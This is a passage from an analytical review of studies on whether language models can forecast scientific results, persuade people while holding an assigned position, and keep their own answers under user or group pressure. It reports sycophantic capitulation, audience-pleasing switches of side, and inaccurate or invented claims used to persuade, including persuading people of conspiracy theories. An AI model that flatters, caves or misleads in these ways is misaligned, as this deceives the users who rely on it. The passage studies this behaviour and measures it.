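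Vivalt's study could have included the full test if economists had forecast the same questions. A few papers account for much of the models' squared error. On those papers, the models either missed something that economists knew or, if the results would have surprised economists too, did no better than the consensus. Vivalt also suggests that the models' overall accuracy may reflect badly on economics, because many studies only modestly change what people already believed. A model can forecast such results well without disagreeing with the experts.

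The platform that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied collects human forecasts before results are known, and researchers can't recreate those forecasts afterwards. They had results for only 66 of the 100 projects. If results for any of the other 34 first appear after a model's training cutoff, researchers could use them to compare that model with the pooled human forecast, including on the results that people got most wrong.

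## Forecasting results in neuroscience, the natural sciences and machine learning

Vivalt's study had no human forecasters, but several tests in other sciences compare models with experts. Models beat the experts in neuroscience and machine learning but only matched them across physics, biology and chemistry. Of these tests, the neuroscience one involved the least actual forecasting.

### Picking out the real abstract

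*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the results, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the original.

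People read both versions and chose one. The models never had to answer a question. The researchers fed each version to a model separately, measured its perplexity and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For a text of *t* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₜ) / *t*)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the exponential of the average log loss that pretraining minimises, so BrainBench tests fairly directly whether next-token prediction has taught a model how neuroscience experiments tend to turn out.

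The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent, and each scored higher than the 171 experts' average of 63.4 per cent. Counting only answers from the fifth of experts who rated their own expertise highest on each question raised the human average to 66.2 per cent. Both human figures are averages of individual results, and pooling the experts' votes would probably have produced a higher score.

Base models outperformed their chat-trained versions (p = 0.002). This is some evidence against the necessity version of the claim, which attributes consensus-shaped output to next-token prediction. However, chat training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text that isn't a conversation, so perplexity may understate the chat versions' knowledge.

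Some of the 2023 papers could have been in the training data. To check for memorised text, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but has a low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the abstracts didn't. But for models with known training data, the measure gave much the same results for papers in the data as for papers outside it, so it can detect a famous speech repeated many times in the data but not a paper the model saw once.

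The other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier papers were more likely to have leaked into the training data as preprints. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and all the test items, and it still beat the experts.

A more serious objection is that BrainBench doesn't test forecasting, because the test-taker only has to recognise the real result, not come up with it. Scientists also write abstracts after they know their results, so even the opening sentences may hint at the answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call the task easy and point out that even a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model scores over 80 per cent.

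Luo and colleagues can answer part of this. When they showed the models only the sentences that differed, accuracy fell sharply, so the models weren't just spotting clumsy edits. The researchers conclude that the models combine the results with the methods and background. Accuracy would also fall if the models had been relying on hints elsewhere in the abstract, although the experts had the same hints and made much less use of them.

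BrainBench shows that models can beat individual experts at recognising a plausible result. It also provides some evidence that the models weren't copying expert opinion. The difficulty of questions for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for experts, at 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Part of this difference arises because the researchers measured difficulty by the size of the perplexity gap for models and by the share of correct answers, a noisier measure, for people.

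### Predicting results that aren't on the page

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments. It has 405 questions on 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry, which specialists wrote from papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the model has to predict what they found. About 40 per cent of the questions are multiple choice, 32 per cent need an answer in words, and 28 per cent need a number within an acceptable range. The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

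The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14 and 26 per cent. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and scored about 20 per cent. The best models scored slightly higher, but the highest of 15 scores is partly luck, so it is safer to say they matched the experts. The weakest models did little better than guessing. If each multiple-choice question has one correct answer among three or four options, someone who guessed on those questions and got the rest wrong would score 10 to 13 per cent overall.

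SciPredict also supports the objection to BrainBench. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers, nearly every model's accuracy dropped on the same experiments. Recognising a result is easier than predicting it. Background facts selected by specialists raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while background the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

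Experts and models differed most clearly in calibration. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20 per cent whatever rating they gave.

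The experts' overall score means they gave the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20). But on those questions a laboratory could reasonably rely on their judgement and spend its money on other experiments. A model with the same overall accuracy is much less useful if nobody can tell which of its answers to trust.

The models did better on questions that experts rated as feasible to predict, as the thesis would suggest, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this difference.

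Other studies have found better calibration. In BrainBench, models were more often right when the gap in perplexity between the two versions was larger. The researchers calculated that gap from the models' probabilities, whereas in SciPredict the models gave a written rating. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence leaves out. Most of the models in Vivalt's study also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. The contrast in SciPredict is large, but it comes from one set of models and one way of asking for their confidence.

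### Ranking experiments with eight hours and a web browser

BrainBench and SciPredict mostly test what a model can answer straight away. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to eight hours, web access and a computer for running simulations, and asked them to rank laboratory experiments by outcome. One task was to rank by yield 13 chemical reactions that differed only in an additive.

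On 100 tasks from published papers, the best set-up's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.478 with the real order, where 1 is perfect and random rankings would average 0. Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, so the results could not have leaked. On these, 12 of the 13 set-ups did significantly better than chance. No experts attempted the tasks, so we can't tell whether the models matched or beat them.

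The models' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. If their errors were independent, two rankings that each correlated at 0.33 with the measurements would correlate at only about 0.11 (0.33²) with each other, so most of the agreement must come from shared errors. Tu and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on the assumption that an outcome rises or falls steadily with some property.

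This is good evidence of a consensus among models, though the choice of tasks probably made that consensus look more harmful than it is. The designers avoided sets of experiments where the outcome steadily rose or fell with one varied quantity, because a model could score well on those by extending the trend. The assumption that a trend will continue would be right more often in an ordinary laboratory.

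### Which of two machine learning ideas works better

Wen and colleagues tested forecasting in machine learning using pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to bypass a chatbot's safety training. The task was to predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

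Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent, and other leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, were no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers, also from before the cutoff. This system scored 77 per cent.

The description "no better than chance" slightly understates the untuned models' performance. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and marked the model wrong if its answer changed, so random guessing each time would score 25 per cent, not 50. A model that gave consistent answers to 70 per cent of the pairs, and was right on 70 per cent of those, would score 49 per cent, nearly double the score from guessing.

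The finding is also out of date. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), reports that on a new set of pairs, GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without fine-tuning and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 77.1 per cent. But these pairs came from public leaderboards, and the main test set included older results that GPT-5 could have seen in training. Mule and colleagues also left out near-ties, which makes the task easier.

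Wen and colleagues checked whether the system could have reached 77 per cent in the original study by picking the newer idea. That shortcut could score well because both methods in a pair come from the same paper, and researchers usually report that their own new method wins. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, though it slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions.

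For the comparison with people, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair, and spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. Here are the results in numbers of pairs:

| | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat even the best experts, whose score is inflated because Wen and colleagues selected them based on their results on these same pairs. But with only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the system's true accuracy could be from about 50 to 78 per cent.

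Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing the belief version of the claim, because it compares a model with a pooled expert judgement. The system got seven more pairs right than the majority did, so it must have been right on at least seven of the 23 pairs that the majority got wrong. But random guessing would have got about 11 or 12 of those 23 right.

The experts also had little consensus to contradict. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time. If five people vote by tossing coins, each will agree with the majority 68.75 per cent of the time on average, because their own votes help to decide it. The experts' rate was close to that, so most of the majority's errors were probably on questions where the experts had no firm shared view. A full test of the belief version would use results that surprised experts who did have a firm shared view.

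Finally, Wen and colleagues tested the system on unpublished work, using ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out. They paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to improve on. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. It can't have seen these results beforehand, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time. Always choosing the standard method would have scored higher if that method won two-thirds of the pairs. No experts judged these pairs, so the evidence that the system outperforms people comes only from the 45 published ones.

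### How much an idea will change the score

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the score that a change to a program would produce. This requires estimating how much the change helps or hurts, which choosing the better of two ideas does not. They took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and started from a middling solution to each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and carried out 288 changes, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. After exclusions, 269 changes remained.

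The researchers expressed every change in standard deviations of the actual changes in the same competition. One competition was to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, a strong clue that somebody gave a pizza. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted a fall of 0.54. In another competition, Astra was asked to design a change to a dog breed classifier that would make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that Astra's change would lower the score by 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00.

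Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster. It got the direction right for 82 per cent of the ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the outcomes, so a straight line based on them can explain 49 per cent of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49).

Bansal and colleagues then fitted a line that gives the average *prediction* for each *actual* change. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 standard deviations went with a predicted improvement of about 1.2. The slope was below 1 for all five models, and the researchers conclude that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. If that is right, the models' forecasts would be too close to the average, much as the regression-to-the-mean thesis implies.

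But this conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1 on this line. Suppose each result is the sum of two coin tosses, worth +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and a forecaster sees only the first coin. The best forecast is the value of that coin. Results average +1 when the forecast is +1, and −1 when it is −1, so the forecasts are calibrated. Yet when the result is +2, the forecast was only +1, and when the result is −2, the forecast was only −1. A line that gives the average forecast for each result has a slope of 0.5, because nobody could have seen the second coin. R² is also 0.5.

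The two figures match for any calibrated forecaster. For predictions *P* and actual changes *A*,

slope = Cov(*P*, *A*) / Var(*A*)

R² = Cov(*P*, *A*)² / (Var(*P*) × Var(*A*))

If the outcomes for each predicted value average exactly that value, then Cov(*P*, *A*) equals Var(*P*), and both expressions reduce to Var(*P*) / Var(*A*). A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49 on this line, and Opus 5.5's slope was steeper. Galton's comparison of tall men with their parents shows the same effect.

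To find out whether forecasts are too timid, one has to fit the line the other way round and ask what actually happened, on average, for each prediction. The slope of that line is Cov(*P*, *A*) / Var(*P*), which equals R² divided by the first slope. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its forecasts were somewhat too extreme. Bansal and colleagues do not report this reversed slope. The last column of the table is a new calculation from their rounded figures:

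| | Direction right | R² | Slope, prediction on outcome | Slope, outcome on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five models exaggerated, as GPT-4 did with survey experiments, but much less. The exaggeration hardly matters for Opus 5.5, because most of its error comes from variation in the outcomes that it couldn't predict. If the variance of the outcomes is 1 and the forecasts are right on average, multiplying all the forecasts by 0.8 would reduce the mean squared error only from about 0.54 to 0.51.

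Some of that was probably unpredictable for anyone, because the researchers ran each idea only once and training results vary by chance. Other features of the design make the models look better. The competitions are old and public, so the models may have learned from other people's solutions what works. The study also deliberately included harmful ideas, which spreads out the results and makes a high R² easier to get than with only ideas a researcher would seriously consider. No people made predictions, so the study is evidence that models have some foresight about experiments, but not that they have more than experts.

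*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human researchers on a related skill, choosing which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new machine learning problems and kept them private. A model or a human researcher chose each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Twenty-four experts took part, and the best human attempt at each problem was used for comparison. To reach the same score, the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

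That is a stronger human standard than the average expert in BrainBench, and Opus 5.5 beat it. But the model saw each experiment's result before choosing the next, so it could have done well by learning quickly from failures, without forecasting any single result better than the experts. No expert had predicted that the winning approaches would fail, so the model could also have beaten the experts' results without contradicting anything they believed.

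## Persuasion experiments in which models argue a fixed position

Persuasion experiments come closer than forecasting tests to settling whether models can argue and hold a definite position instead of hedging, because a forecaster never has to defend an answer. Researchers tell a model which side of an issue to argue, have it talk to people who may disagree, and measure how much those people's opinions change.

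In these experiments, someone else chooses the model's position. The model may argue it well without having a view of its own, as a barrister can for a client. To find out whether a model keeps an answer it reached itself, researchers need a different test, in which a user or a group of other models disagrees with it.

### Earlier trials

Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. Some later systems matched or beat crowd workers, members of the public paid to do small tasks online. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then ran three much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

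They tried eight ways of prompting the models to persuade. Asking the model for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

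A model that could only hedge would hardly have moved opinion. The issues were also politically balanced, so the models probably didn't succeed just by repeating the more popular view. But the study had no human persuaders for comparison, so it couldn't show whether 10 points was a lot.

### Models against champions and professionals

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

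In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with a persuader who argued for that position. The persuader was either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. The models were instructed to persuade by supplying information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six exchanges.

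A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. People's ratings can change simply because they answer the same question twice, so the researchers measured every persuader's effect relative to this group.

They recruited four classes of human persuader:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
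| Random laypeople | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 13 practice conversations | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 members of the public who had competed over four rounds to change people's minds. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and the other persuaders had to argue the same ones.

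The top tenth of the random laypeople earned an extra £10, while each of the other classes competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which rose with their effect relative to the models'.

The models moved opinion by about 13 points, well ahead of every class of human persuader. They led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. No individual person did better than the models' average. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, but the individual estimates are rough because each debater had only about 20 conversations.

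The models also converted a larger share of opponents than human persuaders did. Of the people who disagreed with a position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the class of persuader. Someone who starts just below the midpoint of the scale counts as converted after only a small shift, so these percentages make the change sound larger than the average shift in opinion. But they show that the models did more than strengthen the views of people who already agreed.

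The chat rules probably put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. To keep AI-generated text out, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A debater with eight hours of research notes had to retype anything she wanted to use. A canvasser's or debater's skills may also depend partly on voice and presence, so the results apply only to typed conversation between strangers.

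### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the models

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

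After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The models' lead was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table above is lower than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with model conversations from all three experiments, not just their own.)

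Hackenburg and colleagues also handicapped the models in a constrained condition, requiring their messages to average about as many words as the debaters' had in the first experiment and delaying each reply by about a minute and a half. The table gives the results, and its last column compares each group with unconstrained models in the same experiment. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent.

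| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion relative to unconstrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Constrained models | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained models | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The constrained models had an estimated lead of 0.0 points over the coached debaters, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Most or all of the models' lead without the constraint therefore depends on writing more text, writing it faster, or both. The constraint changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

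Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends on the number of factual claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Constraining the models lowered ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood.

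But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Unconstrained models made about 3.1 times as many claims as constrained ones and were 4.2 points more persuasive. If claims explained that difference, and each doubling of claims had the same effect, then constrained models should have beaten the coached debaters too, because they made about 2.6 times as many claims:

4.2 × log 2.6 / log 3.1 ≈ 3.5 points

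The debaters made no more claims than the constrained models, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive. Their conversations were also shorter, averaging 4.7 exchanges compared with 6.4 for the constrained models. The experiment did not randomly assign the number of claims, so persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways, such as knowing the subject better.

When held to human length and speed, the models were as persuasive as champion debaters who had spent weeks preparing, and about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public. This weakens the popular reading of the study that models have found better arguments than the best human debaters, since they seem to win by quantity. It is still evidence against the stance version of the claim, because a persuader who kept hedging would be unlikely to do as well.

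### Donations and lasting effects

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers asked for donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group chatted about something neutral. They all then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

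Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The ratio between these effects, more than three to one, is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. But giving up a few pence of a bonus is a small sacrifice, and few people need convincing that helping children is good, so this experiment is better evidence that models can get people to act than that they can defend a contested position.

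The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after a conversation about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

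### How accurate the claims were

People are poor at noticing when a persuader gets the facts wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

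The 2025 trials have the most detailed figures on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81 per cent did.

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

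The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion didn't increase. The inaccurate claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones.

A model that invents a statistic departs from what most sources say, so its output isn't consensus-shaped. But an invented statistic is neither good nor true, so it isn't evidence against the single-output version of the regression-to-the-mean thesis, which only concerns departures that are.

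### Arguing a side and choosing one

These experiments refute the claim that language models can only take consensus stances, at least when the position is assigned. The models kept arguing for their side in conversations with people who disagreed, and changed minds. The evidence also covers unpopular positions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories.

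A defender of the wider thesis can accept all of this, because arguing an unpopular position doesn't require an original argument. People have published cases for and against every major British policy, and a model learns both the minority's and the majority's arguments in pretraining. A model could take all 37 of its claims in a conversation from newspapers and government reports and still beat a debater who can type only three. The persuasion experiments didn't assess whether any of the arguments were new, so they are not evidence against the single-output version.

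The models also could not choose their positions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They first asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

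Next, the experimenters told each model that it would have to persuade a judge who probably disagreed with its earlier answer, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to favour, but rarely switched when the judge was not described. This supports the suspicion that models adapt their positions to the audience, but the task was to persuade, and a person who wanted to win would also be tempted to pick the side the judge already liked.

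In the debates, the models won more often when they argued for their original view. This may reflect the judge's preferences rather than the debaters' conviction. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which in practice received instructions to be objective. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and sides, it picked the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, so it evidently favoured particular answers. If language models tend to share opinions on moral questions, a debater arguing for its original view would usually also be arguing for the answer the judge favoured.

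### Keeping an answer when a user disagrees

To test whether a model will keep a position it reached itself, researchers have asked it a question and then told it that its answer is wrong. Older models did badly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts that Laban and colleagues found models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when asked "are you sure?"

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, ran a much more detailed test on eight newer models, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model answered 200 questions. A scripted user then insisted three times on a different answer, either by plain repetition or with one of 12 kinds of added pressure, such as an appeal to authority or a show of despair. Two other models graded the 103,939 replies. This is how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the end, leaving out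 conversations where they had agreed from the start:

| Type of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles, one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles, 4 to 16 clues needed | 29.7% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The logic puzzles are a better test of the thesis than the established facts, where the figure was 1.3 per cent, because a model that sticks to a fact is only repeating what most sources say. The researchers generated the puzzles by program, so a model had no published answer to repeat and had to work each one out.

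The 29.7 per cent figure for the harder puzzles includes many puzzles that the models couldn't solve, so Yang and colleagues checked how often each model solved the same puzzle in its other conversations. Models gave in to the user in 3.5 per cent of conversations (11 of 310) about puzzles they solved at least 80 per cent of the time, and in 35.5 per cent (114 of 321) about puzzles they solved at most 20 per cent of the time. They therefore gave in mostly because they didn't know the answer, and in that case following a confident user is not unreasonable.

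Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also took the test with maximum reasoning. Neither gave in on any puzzle or mathematical problem, in 548 conversations for Claude and 648 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of Claude's replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit and weren't counted, so its record on those problems might otherwise have been worse.

This is good evidence that a model can hold a position it reached itself, at least when it can check the answer. But solving a puzzle doesn't require a model to disagree with informed opinion, whereas one model's conclusion about Erdős's unit distance conjecture contradicted what experts believed.

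On contested policies, the test can't distinguish a firm model from an evasive one. Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in only 0.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 51.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a model that politely refused to take any side would get the same score as Grok. That refusal is the hedging the stance version describes. The strongest result in favour of the stance version is the 77 per cent endorsement rate for personal choices. When a question has no checkable answer and developers haven't trained the model to stay neutral, the model usually ends up endorsing whatever the user wants to do.

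Results also vary widely between models and tasks. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models eight times after each correct answer to a factual question. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely available OpenAI model, changed its answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions (about 5 per cent). Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664 (52 per cent), although it often returned to the correct answer later.

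One of the eight challenges was "Most people disagree with this. Are you sure you're correct?" If models generally tended toward the majority view, this should have been among the most effective challenges for all of them. It worked particularly well on Claude 4.5 but had little effect on the GPT models. Suggesting a specific wrong answer worked on every model.

A model's firmness on one kind of question is a poor guide to its firmness on another. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always stood by simple facts in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but they did much worse on questions about images. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), they and two other models gave in to a user between 57 and 78 per cent of the time, even about things that were plainly visible. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in only about 5 to 12 per cent of the time.

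A high rate of changed answers isn't always a fault. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, that it didn't seem right. When Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, it dropped 13.6 per cent of its correct answers but corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. It had been right on 66 per cent of the questions at first, so its accuracy changed by

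0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7 points

Accuracy instead fell slightly when replies were limited to 96 tokens. Tests that challenge only correct answers, like the one by Li and colleagues, would miss the benefit and can make a stubborn model look better than one that reconsiders.

### Keeping an answer when a majority disagrees

The thesis concerns what most people or sources say, so group pressure is the most relevant kind. People also give way to it. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as a baseline, participants went along with a unanimous wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time.

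*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment for six leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, such as one about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good, 100 times per sentence. The model then chose between its favourite word, an alternative and two unrelated words. Finally, it made the same choice after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

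With ten invented participants, the models' use of the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if they had already used that word regularly. The increase was 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning as the favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. The models followed the group when choosing between words they already found plausible, but not when the group's word changed the sense of the sentence.

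This pull towards consensus appeared in all six models. But more than one word can fit a gap, so a model can switch words without making its answer wrong. The experiment used only ten sentences and doesn't show how often a model would give up a correct answer to agree with a group.

Models change their answers even when nobody disagrees, which also complicates experiments in which several models discuss a question. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o questions on which their answers differed. When the copies answered again without seeing one another's answers, 37 per cent of the answers changed anyway. Of the answers that had stayed the same, 29.3 per cent changed to match another copy's once the copies could see one another's answers. Without such a check, researchers would mistake much of this ordinary variation for the effect of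 social pressure.

A model that holds out against a group may be relying on what it has already written. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), researchers had a unanimous group assert a wrong answer to questions that depend on an intermediate fact. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89 per cent when the researchers hid it. Yet when the researchers examined the internal activity of four models that had given in, they could still often detect the intermediate fact that supported the original, correct answer.

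## The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 and most specialists believed. This is the most direct evidence against the belief version of the claim, that models cannot be right where expert consensus is wrong. The experts' view had been on record for decades, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whatever answer they expected.

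### Counting pairs of points

The unit distance problem is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly 1 unit apart when *n* points lie on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains it with nine dots. In a line, they make eight pairs an inch apart, and in a three-by-three grid they make 12. With *n* points, a line gives *n* − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2*n*.

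Erdős got more pairs at distance 1 from the grid by counting a different distance and rescaling. In a 10 × 10 grid, 180 pairs of points are neighbours, but 288 pairs are a knight's move apart, because a knight can move in eight directions and a step to a neighbour can go in only four. A knight's move has length √5, since 1² + 2² = 5, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts those 288 pairs at distance 1. In a large grid, the distance √65 gives even more pairs, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which allows 16 directions.

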